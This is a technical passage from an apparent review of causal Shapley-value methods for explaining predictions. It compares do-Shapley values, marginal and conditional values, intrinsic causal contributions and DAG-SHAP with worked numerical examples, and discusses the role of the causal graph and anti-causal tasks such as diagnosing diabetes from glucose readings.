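The definition of conditional values does not seem to be responsible for the negative correlations. For the graph without hidden confounders, one can calculate conditional and do-Shapley values exactly from the published equations. Averaged over the cases that occur, their rank correlation is about 0.8, or 0.7 if one ranks by absolute size. The $-0.74$ must therefore be due in good part to how Jung and colleagues estimated the conditional values or made the comparison. The test is also small. Three features have only six orders and eight coalitions, so one could compute the average exactly, and drawing 20 orders at random shows little about what happens with 20 features.

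An appendix tests the estimators on the streaming service example, which has nine features, using up to 10,000 rows and 100 random orders. Double machine learning again had the lowest error. The average attributions seem less plausible, because bug reports rank first at 0.13, just above product need and ad spend at 0.12 each, even though the coefficient in the retention equation is 0.015 for bug reports and 0.9 for product need. This may be partly because the estimators assume discrete features and several of these are continuous.

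### One model for every coalition

Each of the three estimators needs models tailored to the coalition, and for more complicated graphs the formula also changes from one coalition to the next. Parafita and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using do-Shapley values. They propose fitting a single SCM and computing every coalition's value from it.

The analyst supplies the graph. The SCM models each variable as a trainable function of its parents, its noise and any hidden common causes. The analyst can choose almost any distribution for the noise and hidden causes. Training adjusts the functions until the SCM reproduces the joint distribution of the data. To compute $v(S)$, the analyst runs the fitted SCM many times with the members of $S$ held at their fixed values and averages the outcomes. Parafita and colleagues call this approach estimand-agnostic because it does not require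 deriving an estimand, the formula that expresses an effect in observable probabilities.

The fitted equations may differ greatly from the real ones without changing the estimated effect, as long as that effect is identifiable. An identifiable effect depends only on the graph and the joint distribution, and the fitted SCM matches the real one in both. If the effect is not identifiable, even a perfect fit can give the wrong effect. Witter and colleagues give an example with one feature $X$, an outcome $Y$ and a hidden cause $U$. In one SCM, $X = U$ and $Y = X - U + \text{noise}$. In another, $X = U$ and $Y = \text{noise}$. Both generate the same data because $X - U$ is zero without intervention. But setting $X$ to 2 raises the mean of $Y$ by 2 in the first SCM and does not change it in the second.

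Parafita and colleagues tested the approach on a synthetic process with five features, some of which influence the outcome only through others. They trained a model to predict the outcome, replaced the outcome with the model's predictions, and attributed those. The experiment was repeated 30 times, with 1,000 rows each time. They fitted four kinds of SCM, from a linear one with normal noise to two based on normalizing flows, which are neural networks that transform simple noise into complicated distributions. SCMs that fitted the data better gave do-Shapley values closer to the true ones, and the linear SCM did worst. Marginal Shapley values overstated the importance of two of the direct causes and understated that of the two features that act only through another. These conclusions held when the researchers hid a common cause of two features, though they had to exclude one of the flow-based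 SCMs because it cannot represent hidden causes.

Parafita and colleagues also explained hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, an outcome with no accessible model, and included the noise as an extra player. The hour of the day had the largest average attribution, followed by the noise and then temperature. The SCM therefore leaves a large part of the hour-to-hour variation unexplained, which an attribution among the features alone would not show. Temperatures below about 15 °C and above 35 °C mostly lowered rentals.

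Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has no doubly robust version yet, so it lacks that protection against one wrong model. They also acknowledge that errors in one fitted function can spread to the variables downstream. Training took up to half an hour for their most complex cases, but the trained SCM can then explain any number of new cases.

### Coalitions that share a value

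Many coalitions are redundant. In the chain $A \to B \to Y$, fixing both $A$ and $B$ has the same effect on $Y$ as fixing $B$ alone, because $A$ influences $Y$ only through $B$. By rule 3 of do-calculus, one can drop a feature from a coalition whenever the other members block all its directed paths to the outcome. Parafita and colleagues remove every such feature before computing a coalition's value, then reuse the result for any other coalition that reduces to the same set. A coalition is irreducible if no feature can be dropped from it.

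The sprinkler graph makes a good illustration. Let slipperiness be the outcome, and let season, rain, sprinkler and wet pavement be the features. There are 16 coalitions but only eight different values:

| Irreducible set | Largest coalition with the same value | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 |
| Season | Season | 1 |
| Rain | Rain | 1 |
| Sprinkler | Sprinkler | 1 |
| Season, rain | Season, rain | 1 |
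| Season, sprinkler | Season, sprinkler | 1 |
| Rain, sprinkler | Season, rain, sprinkler | 2 |
| Wet pavement | All four | 8 |

Once the pavement's wetness is fixed, rain and the sprinkler no longer matter. The season matters until both rain and the sprinkler are fixed.

Witter and colleagues rewrite the Shapley formula as a sum over these classes. Each class has a smallest and a largest coalition, and one can calculate its total weight from their sizes without listing the coalitions in between. For season, most terms vanish:

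$$\phi_{\text{season}} = \tfrac14\bigl[v(\text{season}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac1{12}\bigl[v(\text{season, rain}) - v(\text{rain})\bigr] + \tfrac1{12}\bigl[v(\text{season, sprinkler}) - v(\text{sprinkler})\bigr].$$

To find the classes, their algorithm starts with the full set of features and finds its irreducible set, which here is wet pavement alone. Removing wet pavement leaves season, rain and sprinkler, the largest coalition of another class. The irreducible set of that class is rain and sprinkler, so the algorithm next removes each of these separately, and it continues this way until it reaches the empty set. It skips every coalition that is neither the largest in its class nor the irreducible set. With $r$ classes, $n$ features, $e$ arrows and a time $T$ to compute one value, computing the exact do-Shapley values takes $O(r(n + e + T))$ time.

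How much computation this saves depends on $r$. Witter and colleagues' conference slides show the two extremes. A chain of $n$ features has only $n + 1$ classes, counting the empty one. If every feature has its own arrow to the outcome, no feature blocks another and all $2^n$ coalitions are irreducible. The second case applies to any prediction model that uses all its inputs, so the shortcut helps mainly when explaining real-world outcomes rather than model predictions. Parafita and colleagues reply that a model should seldom use all available features, since some add nothing once the outcome's direct causes are known.

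On random graphs with up to 20 features, Parafita and colleagues found that the share of coalitions left after reduction approached the graph's density. When each possible arrow had a 10% chance of appearing, roughly 10% of coalitions remained. The reduction made the computation about ten times faster than evaluating every coalition and twice as fast as storing results for repeated ones. The gain was much smaller in a single trial with 100 features and 1,000 random orders, because random orders seldom hit the same class twice when there are so many classes. That trial took 21 minutes with the reduction, 25 with ordinary storage and 26 with neither.

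Witter and colleagues also offer an estimator for a limited budget. It moves from each class it has visited to neighbouring classes, favouring those with large weights, and never computes the same value twice. If the budget covers all $r$ classes, the result is exact.

They tested both methods on TALENT, a collection of tabular datasets. For 156 datasets, they learned a causal graph from the data, removed features with no directed path to the target, and fitted the structural equations with gradient boosting. The number of classes was often far below $2^n$. With the same budget, their estimators had lower errors than two leading methods that ignore the graph, and the difference reached several orders of magnitude as the budget approached $r$. At a budget of $r$, only rounding error remained, while the other two methods were still inexact at twice that budget.

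The "true" values in this comparison came from the fitted SCMs, so the experiment measures how accurately each method computes the do-Shapley values of a given SCM. A method could score perfectly even if every arrow in that SCM were backwards. The number of classes also depends on the learned graphs. The search used a score that penalizes additional parameters, which favours graphs with few arrows and therefore few classes.

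### Testing single features is enough

The condition of Jung and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary, so every coalition may still be identifiable in a graph that fails it. Parafita and colleagues had to test coalitions one by one as they came up, and a late failure would waste all the work before it. Witter and colleagues prove that if the $n$ interventions on single features are all identifiable, so is every coalition, which means only those $n$ need to be tested.

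Their proof relies on a structure called a hedge, which is known to exist whenever an effect is not identifiable. A hedge is two nested groups of variables, each connected by hidden common causes. The larger group contains at least one variable that is intervened on, and the smaller group contains none. Witter and colleagues show that if a hedge makes a coalition's effect unidentifiable, it also makes the effect of some single feature unidentifiable. That feature either belongs to the coalition or can affect the outcome only through it.

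A chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$ shows how much the new test adds. Let one hidden cause affect $X_1$ and $X_3$, and let another affect $X_1$ and $Y$. The path $X_3 \leftrightarrow X_1 \leftrightarrow Y$ joins $X_3$ to its child, so the graph fails the earlier condition. Yet all three single effects are identifiable. The hard one is that of $X_3$. Adjusting for $X_1$ gives the joint distribution of $X_3$ and $Y$ under an intervention on $X_2$:

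$$P(x_3, y \mid do(x_2)) = \sum_{x_1} P(x_3, y \mid x_1, x_2)\,P(x_1).$$

Under that intervention, $X_1$ no longer influences any other variable and is only a collider between the two hidden causes. Nothing confounds $X_3$ and $Y$, so $P(y \mid do(x_3)) = P(y \mid x_3, do(x_2))$, which is the joint distribution $P(x_3, y \mid do(x_2))$ divided by $P(x_3 \mid do(x_2))$.

Witter and colleagues also state the converse, that a do-Shapley value is identifiable only if every single effect is. This claim is right for the full set of values but too strong for one feature's value. In the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to Y$ with a hidden common cause of $X_2$ and $Y$, the effect of $X_2$ is not identifiable. But $X_1$ adds nothing once $X_2$ is fixed, so its do-Shapley value is $\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr]$, and both terms are identifiable from the data.

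### Dependence on the causal graph

All these results take the graph as given. To see what a mistake costs, return to the three binary features and suppose the analyst believes that $C$ comes first and influences $A$ and $B$, with another arrow from $A$ to $B$. These arrows can reproduce any joint distribution of the three features, so the analyst's SCM fits perfectly. With the same equation for the outcome and exact arithmetic, the case in which all features equal 1 comes out as follows:

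| Graph | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B cause C (correct) | 0.617 | 0.673 | 0.101 |
| C causes A and B (wrong) | 0.464 | 0.467 | 0.459 |

The share of $C$ is more than four times too large. Double machine learning would not help, because it protects against a poor estimate of $\mu$ or $h$, but the graph determines which variables go into both. In this example, the independence of $A$ and $B$ is evidence against the wrong graph, which would produce it only by coincidence. If $A$ and $B$ had a hidden common cause, as in Jung and colleagues' other version, the data would not provide this evidence.

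A missing arrow can have a more drastic effect, because a feature without a directed path to the outcome gets a value of exactly zero. Parafita and colleagues applied their method to a health survey with ten features and drew the graph by "common sense". The graph has no directed path from smoking to diabetes, so smoking gets no credit, although it is an established risk factor for type 2 diabetes. High blood pressure, which the graph treats as a direct cause, is among the three most important features. They present the study as an illustration and warn against drawing medical conclusions from it.

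When the graph is learned from data, errors in the graph can distort the attributions. *Causal SHAP* (2025) proposes a different attribution that multiplies each feature's Shapley weights by its share of the total causal effects in a graph found by causal discovery. There too, a feature with no path to the target scores zero, so missing a single arrow can give a real cause a score of zero. The discovery algorithm that Witter and colleagues used returns a class of graphs that fit the data equally well, and they used a greedy procedure to reduce each class to one graph. Another graph in the same class could have given different do-Shapley values, or led them to remove different features before the calculation.

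Jung and colleagues varied the quality of their statistical models but always used the correct graph, as did Parafita and colleagues in their synthetic tests. Parafita and colleagues list sensitivity to a wrong graph as a limitation of their method, and Witter and colleagues leave studying this sensitivity to future work.

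## Whether indirect influence should earn credit

Causal Shapley values can credit a feature that the model does not use. In the two-feature chain, season received 1 of the 6 units by which the prediction exceeded the average, although the model used only temperature. This looks like a mistake as a description of the model, but whether it is one depends on what the intervention changes.

### Program inputs and features of the world

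*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) predates the work of Heskes and colleagues and criticizes conditional values, but its argument also applies to causal values. Like Jung and colleagues, it uses an example with two binary features that always agree. The model returns the first feature, yet conditional values give half the credit to the second, which the model doesn't use. The null-player property doesn't prevent this, because observing the second feature reveals the first and so changes the value function. Causal values give the second feature the same credit if it causes the first.

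To avoid crediting unused inputs, Janzing and colleagues intervene on the program's inputs instead of the features in the world. They draw a graph with two versions of every feature, the true one and the input entered into the program. Arrows run from each true feature to its input and from each input to the prediction, but not between inputs. Fixing some inputs therefore leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, which gives marginal values. The derivation requires knowing only that a program's inputs cause its output. It doesn't depend on how the true features influence each other or on the direction of the arrows between them and the real outcome.

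The designers of SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley explanations, defined its values by the conditional average and used the marginal average as an approximation, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues conclude from the argument above that, contrary to the usual view, the marginal average is the right definition, and that attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately are misguided.

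*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* supports them by showing that, with two features, conditional values equal the average of the asymmetric values under the two opposite arrows. In the earlier model $f = x_1 + 2x_2$, for example, season gets 4 if it causes temperature and 0.5 if temperature causes it, and the average, 2.25, is season's conditional value. Conditioning therefore amounts to assuming that each feature causes the other half the time. The paper considers this a basic flaw, but it considers the impossible combinations that marginal values create, such as a child with a driving licence, a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation. It still welcomes attempts to add real causal information.

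### The case for root causes

Heskes and colleagues accept the formula but decline to separate the inputs from the features they record. They object mainly that marginal values contain only direct effects. Suppose a genetic marker raises cholesterol, and a model predicts heart disease from cholesterol alone. The marker's marginal value is zero however strongly it affects cholesterol, so the explanation leaves out the root cause. They also object that two equally warm days, one in October and one in December, get similar explanations from marginal values.

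A program that reads only the temperature treats the two days alike, and an explanation of the program should reflect that. The objection about the two days therefore matters only to someone who wants to know how the season led to the forecast.

Both sides can use the graph with two versions of every feature. Marginal values come from intervening on the inputs, and causal values from intervening on the true features, which can also change other features' inputs through the arrows between true features. In the salary example, the marginal 0.705 is the expected prediction after typing in a degree, and the interventional 0.799 is the expected prediction after giving the employee a degree. The two numbers don't conflict, because marginal values describe how the program computes its prediction, while causal values also include how features affect one another in the world.

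### Checking a model for a forbidden feature

The distinction matters most when a rule forbids using a feature. Janzing and colleagues mention fair decisions as one reason for wanting to know why an algorithm reached its result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a lender's applicants are women, and that 80% of the men and 40% of the women work full-time. One model gives everyone a score of 0.2, plus 0.5 for full-time work, and ignores sex. Another model does the same but adds 0.1 for women. If sex influences working hours and nothing confounds the two, a woman who works part-time gets these attributions for sex:

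| Model | Marginal | Causal | Direct part of causal | Indirect part of causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores sex | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Adds 0.1 for women | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

An auditor who relied on the causal total would accuse the wrong model. The model that ignores sex has a nonzero total, while the model that uses it has a total of zero because the bonus for women exactly offsets the effect of their shorter hours. The marginal value and the direct part both correctly identify the model that uses sex. A nonzero result for either measure proves that the model uses the feature, but a zero for one applicant doesn't prove that the model ignores it, because effects in different coalitions can cancel. With access to the model, the auditor can switch the recorded sex of many applicants and see whether any score changes.

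If the rule also covers disadvantages that reach women through their working hours, the marginal value of sex is the wrong measure, because it is zero for any model that does not use sex as an input. The indirect part of the causal value shows such a disadvantage if the causal graph is right, but it misses proxies that are not effects of the protected feature. If ethnicity and postcode are related only because they share a hidden cause, a model that uses postcode may score ethnic groups differently even though the causal value of ethnicity is zero. Conditional values would reflect this difference.

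### When a model's inputs reveal causes in the world

A common way to explain a model is to change one input while keeping the others fixed. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, call the resulting change in the prediction a model intervention effect. They stress that it reflects only association in the world. For example, a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will predict more drownings when given higher sales, even though selling ice cream doesn't cause drownings.

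Under strict conditions, however, the program can reveal something about the world. Cheng and colleagues assume that the data contain every relevant variable, that no feature is an effect of the outcome, that the model has learned the outcome's conditional probabilities exactly, and that the data show no independences except those the causal graph implies. They prove that a feature's average model intervention effect is then nonzero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. Once the direct causes are fixed, no other feature adds information about the outcome, so an exact model does not respond to it. For instance, if the data recorded how many people went swimming, the model might no longer rely on ice cream sales.

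The analyst only needs to know that none of the $m$ features is an effect of the outcome, not how the features influence one another. This means checking $m$ features, whereas a full causal order involves about $m^2/2$ pairs of them.

Hidden variables weaken the result. A feature can have a nonzero effect because it stands in for an unmeasured direct cause, which Cheng and colleagues accept as a reasonable substitute. It can also have one because the model holds a collider fixed, which links the feature to the outcome through hidden causes. They report that such false positives were rare in their experiments. They advise against any causal reading if a hidden direct cause has no recorded cause or effect. So a marginal attribution can help a domain expert judge whether a model relies on the right variables, but it identifies only direct causes. A genetic marker that acts through cholesterol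 would still receive no credit.

### What a variable adds and what it passes on

Someone who wants to credit indirect influence has to decide how much of it belongs to each variable along the way. Take three trains, each of which waits for the one before. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be their delays in minutes, measured from the average:

$$A = N_A, \qquad B = A + N_B, \qquad C = B + N_C.$$

The independent noise terms $N_A$, $N_B$ and $N_C$ are the delays that the trains add themselves. Suppose that one day train A is 6 minutes later than usual and train B is 8 minutes later, so B has added 2. Fixing A's delay at 6 raises the expected delay of C by 6. Fixing B's delay at 8, with or without fixing A's, raises it by 8. The do-Shapley values are therefore 3 for A and 5 for B. Train B gets the larger share, although 6 of its 8 minutes came from A. On a day when B adds nothing and both trains are 6 minutes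 later than usual, each gets 3, so B gets half the credit even though it only passed on A's delay.

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, propose a measure that gives a mere copy nothing. They substitute the equations into one another until the target depends only on noise terms. In the example,

$$C = N_A + N_B + N_C.$$

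The players are now the noise terms instead of the variables, and the quantity to divide is the target's uncertainty, which one can measure by variance or entropy. Write $\psi(C \mid N_T)$ for the uncertainty about $C$ that remains on average once the noise terms in $T$ are known. The intrinsic causal contribution of variable $j$ is the Shapley average of the reduction

$$\psi(C \mid N_T) - \psi(C \mid N_{T \cup j}).$$

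If the noise terms have variances of 9, 4 and 1, the variance of $C$ is 14, and the contributions are 9 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. In linear models like this one, every order gives the same result, and the method reduces to a simple analysis of variance. Holding B's delay constant would remove 13 of the 14 units of variance, but 9 of those came from A. If B added no noise of its own, its contribution would be zero.

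Noise terms can't be manipulated directly, but Janzing and colleagues give the measure a causal interpretation through what they call structure-preserving interventions. An experimenter looks at the delay of train A, draws an extra delay at random from the usual distribution of $N_B$, and holds train B for that extra time. Train B still depends on A as before, and an observer who sees only the delays could not detect the intervention. But the experimenter now controls the delay that B adds and can measure how much of the variation in C's delay comes from it.

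#### The conflict with causal symmetry

When B merely copies A, setting either delay to 6 has the same effect on C. The causal symmetry axiom of Jung and colleagues therefore requires A and B to receive equal shares. Intrinsic causal contribution violates this axiom because it gives 9 to A and nothing to B. Jung and colleagues add that the method has no axiomatic justification.

The disagreement is more about which question to ask than about a defect in either measure. A railway manager who wants to know where the delays arise should look at train A. A manager who wants C to run on time can send B off on schedule, whatever happened to A, so for this purpose B matters as much as A. Causal symmetry treats two variables alike if they are equally good places to intervene. Janzing and colleagues themselves regard both notions of influence as valid.

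Intrinsic contributions also require more knowledge. Do-Shapley values depend only on what happens under interventions, whereas the noise terms depend on how one writes the equations. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coin tosses. One can write $X_2 = N_2$, where $N_2$ is a fair coin toss, or let $X_2$ be 1 exactly when $X_1$ and $N_2$ differ. Both equations produce the same data and the same results under every intervention on $X_1$ or $X_2$. With $X_2$ as the target, there is one bit of entropy to divide. Under the first equation, all of it goes to $X_2$. Under the second, each variable gets half a bit, because $X_1$ and $N_2$ determine $X_2$ together but neither gives any information about it alone.

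Experiments that only set these two variables cannot decide between the answers. An assumption such as additive noise can, because one can then compute a variable's noise by subtracting its expected value given its parents from its observed value. The method also explains variation across a population, not a single prediction. Like do-Shapley values, it gives no credit to effects of the target.

### Attributing credit to arrows

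Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, also want to separate what a feature adds from what it passes on, but for single predictions and without having to recover the noise. Their method, DAG-SHAP, uses the arrows of the causal graph as the players. (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph, a causal graph without loops.)

Sun and colleagues object to the two kinds of causal Shapley value for different reasons. The symmetric kind lets a feature enter the coalition before its causes, so it credits the feature with influence inherited from them, as with train B. The asymmetric kind avoids this by always adding causes first, but then a cause can never gain from a combination with its effect, even when the model uses both and the combination matters. Sun and colleagues call this missing gain "externality". Attribution methods based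 on whole paths, such as Shapley Flow, capture it, but Sun and colleagues think they neglect what intermediate features add themselves.

An edge intervention fixes the value that one feature sends along one arrow. The feature's other arrows still carry whatever value it takes. Fixing all the arrows out of a feature at once is the same as an ordinary intervention on the feature. DAG-SHAP then takes these steps:

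1. List the orders of the arrows in which every arrow into a feature comes before the arrows out of it.
2. In each order, fix the arrows one at a time at the values from the case, and record how much each one changes the expected prediction.
3. Average these changes over the orders.
4. Add up the averages for the arrows that leave each feature.

The train example has only two arrows, A to B and B to C, and one valid order. Fixing the arrow out of A adds 6 minutes and fixing the arrow out of B adds 2, so each train is credited with the delay it added. Asymmetric values give the same result.

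The methods differ if the model reads a cause and its effect together. Suppose $X_2 = X_1 + N$, where $X_1$ and $N$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model multiplies its inputs, $f = x_1 x_2$. The average prediction is 1. For the case $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ the prediction is 3, which leaves 2 to divide:

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric causal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Asymmetric causal | 0 | 2 |
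| DAG-SHAP | 0.67 | 1.33 |

In the asymmetric row, $X_1$ always comes first. Fixing it at 1 leaves the expected product at 1, so $X_1$ gets no credit, although the model would have returned 0 if its input $x_1$ had been 0. In one of DAG-SHAP's three valid orders, the arrow from $X_1$ to the prediction comes last. The model's input $x_2$ is already 3 by then, so the arrow adds 3.

Each arrow into the prediction is an input to the program, so fixing one is the same input change used to compute marginal values. Fixing an arrow between two features changes what happens in the world before the program runs. DAG-SHAP therefore treats the two kinds of influence as separate players and reports both in the same units.

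Sun and colleagues illustrate the advantage of DAG-SHAP over symmetric causal values with $X_1$ uniform between 0 and 1, $X_2 = X_1 + N$ with $N$ uniform on the same range, and $Y = \max(X_1, X_2)$. For the case $(1, 2)$, they report that symmetric causal values give $X_1$ 0.75 and $X_2$ 1.25, while DAG-SHAP gives them 1.5 and 0.5. They argue that $X_1$ should get more because it also acts through $X_2$. These figures use a baseline of 0, but they define efficiency relative to the average of $Y$, which is 1 under the stated distributions. With that baseline, symmetric causal values are 0.25 and 0.75, and DAG-SHAP gives 0.5 to each. DAG-SHAP still gives $X_1$ more credit than symmetric causal values do, but no more than it gives $X_2$.

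#### The experiments

The main experiment has four features. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are uniform between 0 and 10, $X_3$ and $X_4$ each equal $X_1 + X_2$ plus their own noise from the same range, and the outcome is $X_1X_3 + X_2X_4$. Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the outcome and compared five attribution methods with a benchmark. They repeated the comparison on census data about incomes and on data about young men's wages. The table gives the mean absolute difference from the benchmark:

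| Method | Synthetic | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Symmetric causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP also came closest to the benchmark with XGBoost models, but the way the benchmark was built nearly guarantees this. Sun and colleagues split each cause into copies, one for each arrow that leaves it, computed asymmetric causal values on the enlarged graph, and added up the copies' values. Because each copy has a single outgoing arrow, ordering the copies is the same as ordering the arrows, so the benchmark is itself edge-based attribution. The experiment shows that the sampling procedure approximates edge-based attribution well, but it can't test whether that is the right target.

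The method can handle larger graphs. With 100 features and 200 arrows, a run with 128 sampled orders took 57.5 seconds on 128 parallel threads, and two independent runs differed by about 5%. The published pseudocode draws orders at random and discards the invalid ones. That would not work at this size, because the large graph consists of 25 copies of the small one, in which only one order in nine is valid, so only about one in $9^{25}$ random orders would be valid. An implementation has to construct valid orders directly.

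#### In defence of intervening on whole features

Sun and colleagues object that forcing $X_2$ to its observed value without also fixing $X_1$ is incoherent, since the value of $X_2$ may have depended on $X_1$. But an intervention, by definition, overrides a variable's usual causes. A company can promote an employee who has no degree, even if doing so may be unusual, and the result is relevant to anyone deciding whom to promote.

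Edge interventions are often harder to carry out. To fix only the arrow from education to promotion, one would have to convince the promotion board that an employee has a degree while the payroll office knows otherwise. Edge interventions are sometimes possible, as when researchers who study discrimination send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This changes the sex that the employer perceives but not the applicant's education. For a feature such as temperature, it is hard to say what experiment would change a single arrow, except for the arrow into the program.

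Symmetric causal values are also less sensitive to doubtful arrows. In the XOR example, adding an arrow of zero strength left them at ¼ each but moved the asymmetric values to 0 and ½. DAG-SHAP gives ⅙ and ⅓, a shift a third as large. Both shifts occur because the new arrow rules out some orders. DAG-SHAP also requires every arrow in the graph, not just a partial order.

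## Why effects of the target get no importance

Do-Shapley values, intrinsic causal contributions and edge interventions all trace influence from cause to effect. Many prediction tasks instead infer a cause from its effects. A doctor infers a disease from its symptoms, and a handwriting recognition program infers the intended digit from the pixels. Martin and Haufe object that in such anti-causal tasks do-Shapley values give no feature any credit, while causal Shapley values give some features misleading credit. These two defects matter for different purposes.

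### A proof in three lines

Parafita and colleagues prove that a feature $X$ has a do-Shapley value of zero if no directed path leads from it to $Y$.

1. Delete all arrows into $X$ and $S$. Every remaining path from $X$ to $Y$ starts with an arrow out of $X$ but is not directed all the way, so it contains a collider. Neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in $S$, since no arrows lead into $S$ any more, so the path is blocked.
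2. Rule 3 of do-calculus therefore gives $E[Y \mid do(x_S, x)] = E[Y \mid do(x_S)]$, that is, $v_Y(S \cup X) = v_Y(S)$.
3. Every bracket in the Shapley formula is zero, and so is their weighted sum.

Hidden common causes don't change this, because any path from $X$ through one would have to start with an arrow pointing into $X$, and the first step deletes those arrows.

In a graph without loops, an effect of $Y$ can't also be a cause of $Y$. So if all the features are effects of $Y$, every do-Shapley value is zero, however well the features predict $Y$. The total to be divided, $E[Y \mid do(x)] - E[Y]$, is also zero. In the handwriting example, changing the pixels after the digit is written doesn't change which digit the writer meant, so no pixel gets any credit.

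The proof doesn't apply to causal Shapley values, because every input feature, including symptoms and pixels, is a cause of the model's prediction.

### A glucose test after breakfast

Martin and Haufe's example of the patient who ate breakfast before a glucose test makes the difference concrete. In their equations, 15% of patients have diabetes ($Y = 1$). Carbohydrate intake at breakfast, $C$, is normal with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and does not depend on the disease. The glucose reading is

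$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,$$

where the noise $U$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The graph is $Y \to G \leftarrow C$, so no arrow leads to $Y$, and $G$ is a collider.

Take a patient with a large breakfast, $C = 100$, and a reading of $G = 150$. After such a breakfast one would expect a reading of 125 without diabetes and 165 with it. The actual reading is 25 above the first figure and 15 below the second, so it favours diabetes, but not by much. By Bayes' rule, the odds of diabetes are

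$$\frac{0.15}{0.85}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{25^2 - 15^2}{2 \times 10^2}\right) = \frac{0.15}{0.85}\,e^{2} \approx 1.30,$$

which corresponds to a probability of 0.566. The same calculation for any patient gives the best possible predictor,

$$f(c, g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.4g - 0.16c - 43.73)}}.$$

Suppose the model has learned it exactly. Its prediction is then 0.416 above the average of 0.15, and the methods have to divide that difference between breakfast and glucose.

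When only the breakfast is known or fixed, the conditional and causal averages are both 0.15. A large breakfast raises the glucose reading, but the model corrects for exactly this rise, so the average prediction stays the same. The marginal version draws the reading from all patients, as if breakfast had no effect on it. The model then receives ordinary readings paired with a large breakfast, which indicates lower risk, and the average falls to 0.076.

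If we know only the glucose reading, we have to allow for all possible breakfasts. Readings average 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, with a variance of 200 in each group. A reading of 150 multiplies the odds of diabetes by $e^{4.2}$, which makes the conditional value 0.922. The causal and marginal versions both fix the reading at 150 and draw the breakfast from its usual distribution, which gives 0.936. The conditional value is a little lower because a high reading is also evidence of a larger breakfast, raising the expected intake from 60 to about 65.

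| Value function | None | C | G | C and G | Share of C | Share of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.922 | 0.566 | −0.178 | 0.594 |
| Marginal | 0.150 | 0.076 | 0.936 | 0.566 | −0.222 | 0.638 |
| Causal | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.936 | 0.566 | −0.185 | 0.601 |
| do-Shapley | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is constant because neither making patients eat breakfast nor setting the meter's reading changes how many of them have diabetes.

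### Where the criticism applies

The complaint that effects of the target get no importance therefore applies to do-Shapley values but not to causal Shapley values. The glucose reading has a do-Shapley value of zero, even though it is the only feature that is informative about the disease on its own. Its causal Shapley value is 0.601, which is more than the whole rise in the prediction.

Causal Shapley values have a different problem, shown by the score of −0.185 for breakfast. Martin and Haufe computed causal Shapley values for simulated patients, using a model fitted to three million others, and found the same pattern. Scores tended to be more negative for patients who had eaten more carbohydrates. Someone who took these scores for facts about diabetes would conclude that a large breakfast protects against it. They would also mistake a light breakfast for a symptom, because the causal Shapley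 value of breakfast is about +0.37 for a patient who ate only 20 grams and has a reading of 125.

Splitting the score into direct and indirect effects shows why it is negative. The direct part is −0.222, because the model lowers its prediction when someone enters a larger breakfast and leaves the reading unchanged. The indirect part is +0.037, because a larger breakfast raises the reading. When breakfast comes first, the two parts cancel exactly. The whole score therefore comes from the other order, in which the reading is already fixed at 150 and the breakfast accounts for part of it.

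Readers who check these figures against Martin and Haufe's paper will find a mistake in its formulas. In the appendix, Martin and Haufe define both kinds of value by subtracting, inside the bracket, the expectation under $do(X_j)$, where $X_j$ is the feature being scored. They do the same for do-Shapley values in the main text. The original formulas of Jung and colleagues and Heskes and colleagues subtract the expectation under $do(X_S)$, the intervention on the coalition alone. For the patient above, the misprinted formula would give a causal score of +0.208 to breakfast and −0.185 to glucose. Martin and Haufe report negative scores for large breakfasts, which fits the original formula, so the mistake seems to be only in the printed equations. The do-Shapley values are zero under either version.

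### Symptoms that do not affect one another

Breakfast influences the glucose reading, which is why the causal and marginal rows differ. In the simplest anti-causal task they don't. The following result is not in the papers of Heskes and colleagues or Martin and Haufe, but it takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose that $Y$ causes every feature and that the features do not affect one another. Intervening on a coalition $S$ deletes the arrows from $Y$ into $S$. The other features still depend on $Y$ and their own noise exactly as before, so

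$$P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(x_S)) = \sum_y P(y) \prod_{j \notin S} P(X_j \mid y) = P(X_{\bar S}).$$

The interventional average then equals the marginal average for every coalition, so causal Shapley values equal marginal Shapley values. The target has the same role as the hidden common cause in a confounded group of the chain graph.

For example, suppose half of a clinic's patients have an infection. Fever occurs in 80% of the infected and 20% of the others, cough in 60% and 40%, and the two symptoms are independent once we know whether the patient is infected. For a patient with both, the best prediction is $0.48/(0.48 + 0.08) = 0.857$, which leaves 0.357 to divide:

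| Method | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.279 | 0.079 |
| Marginal and causal | 0.292 | 0.065 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |

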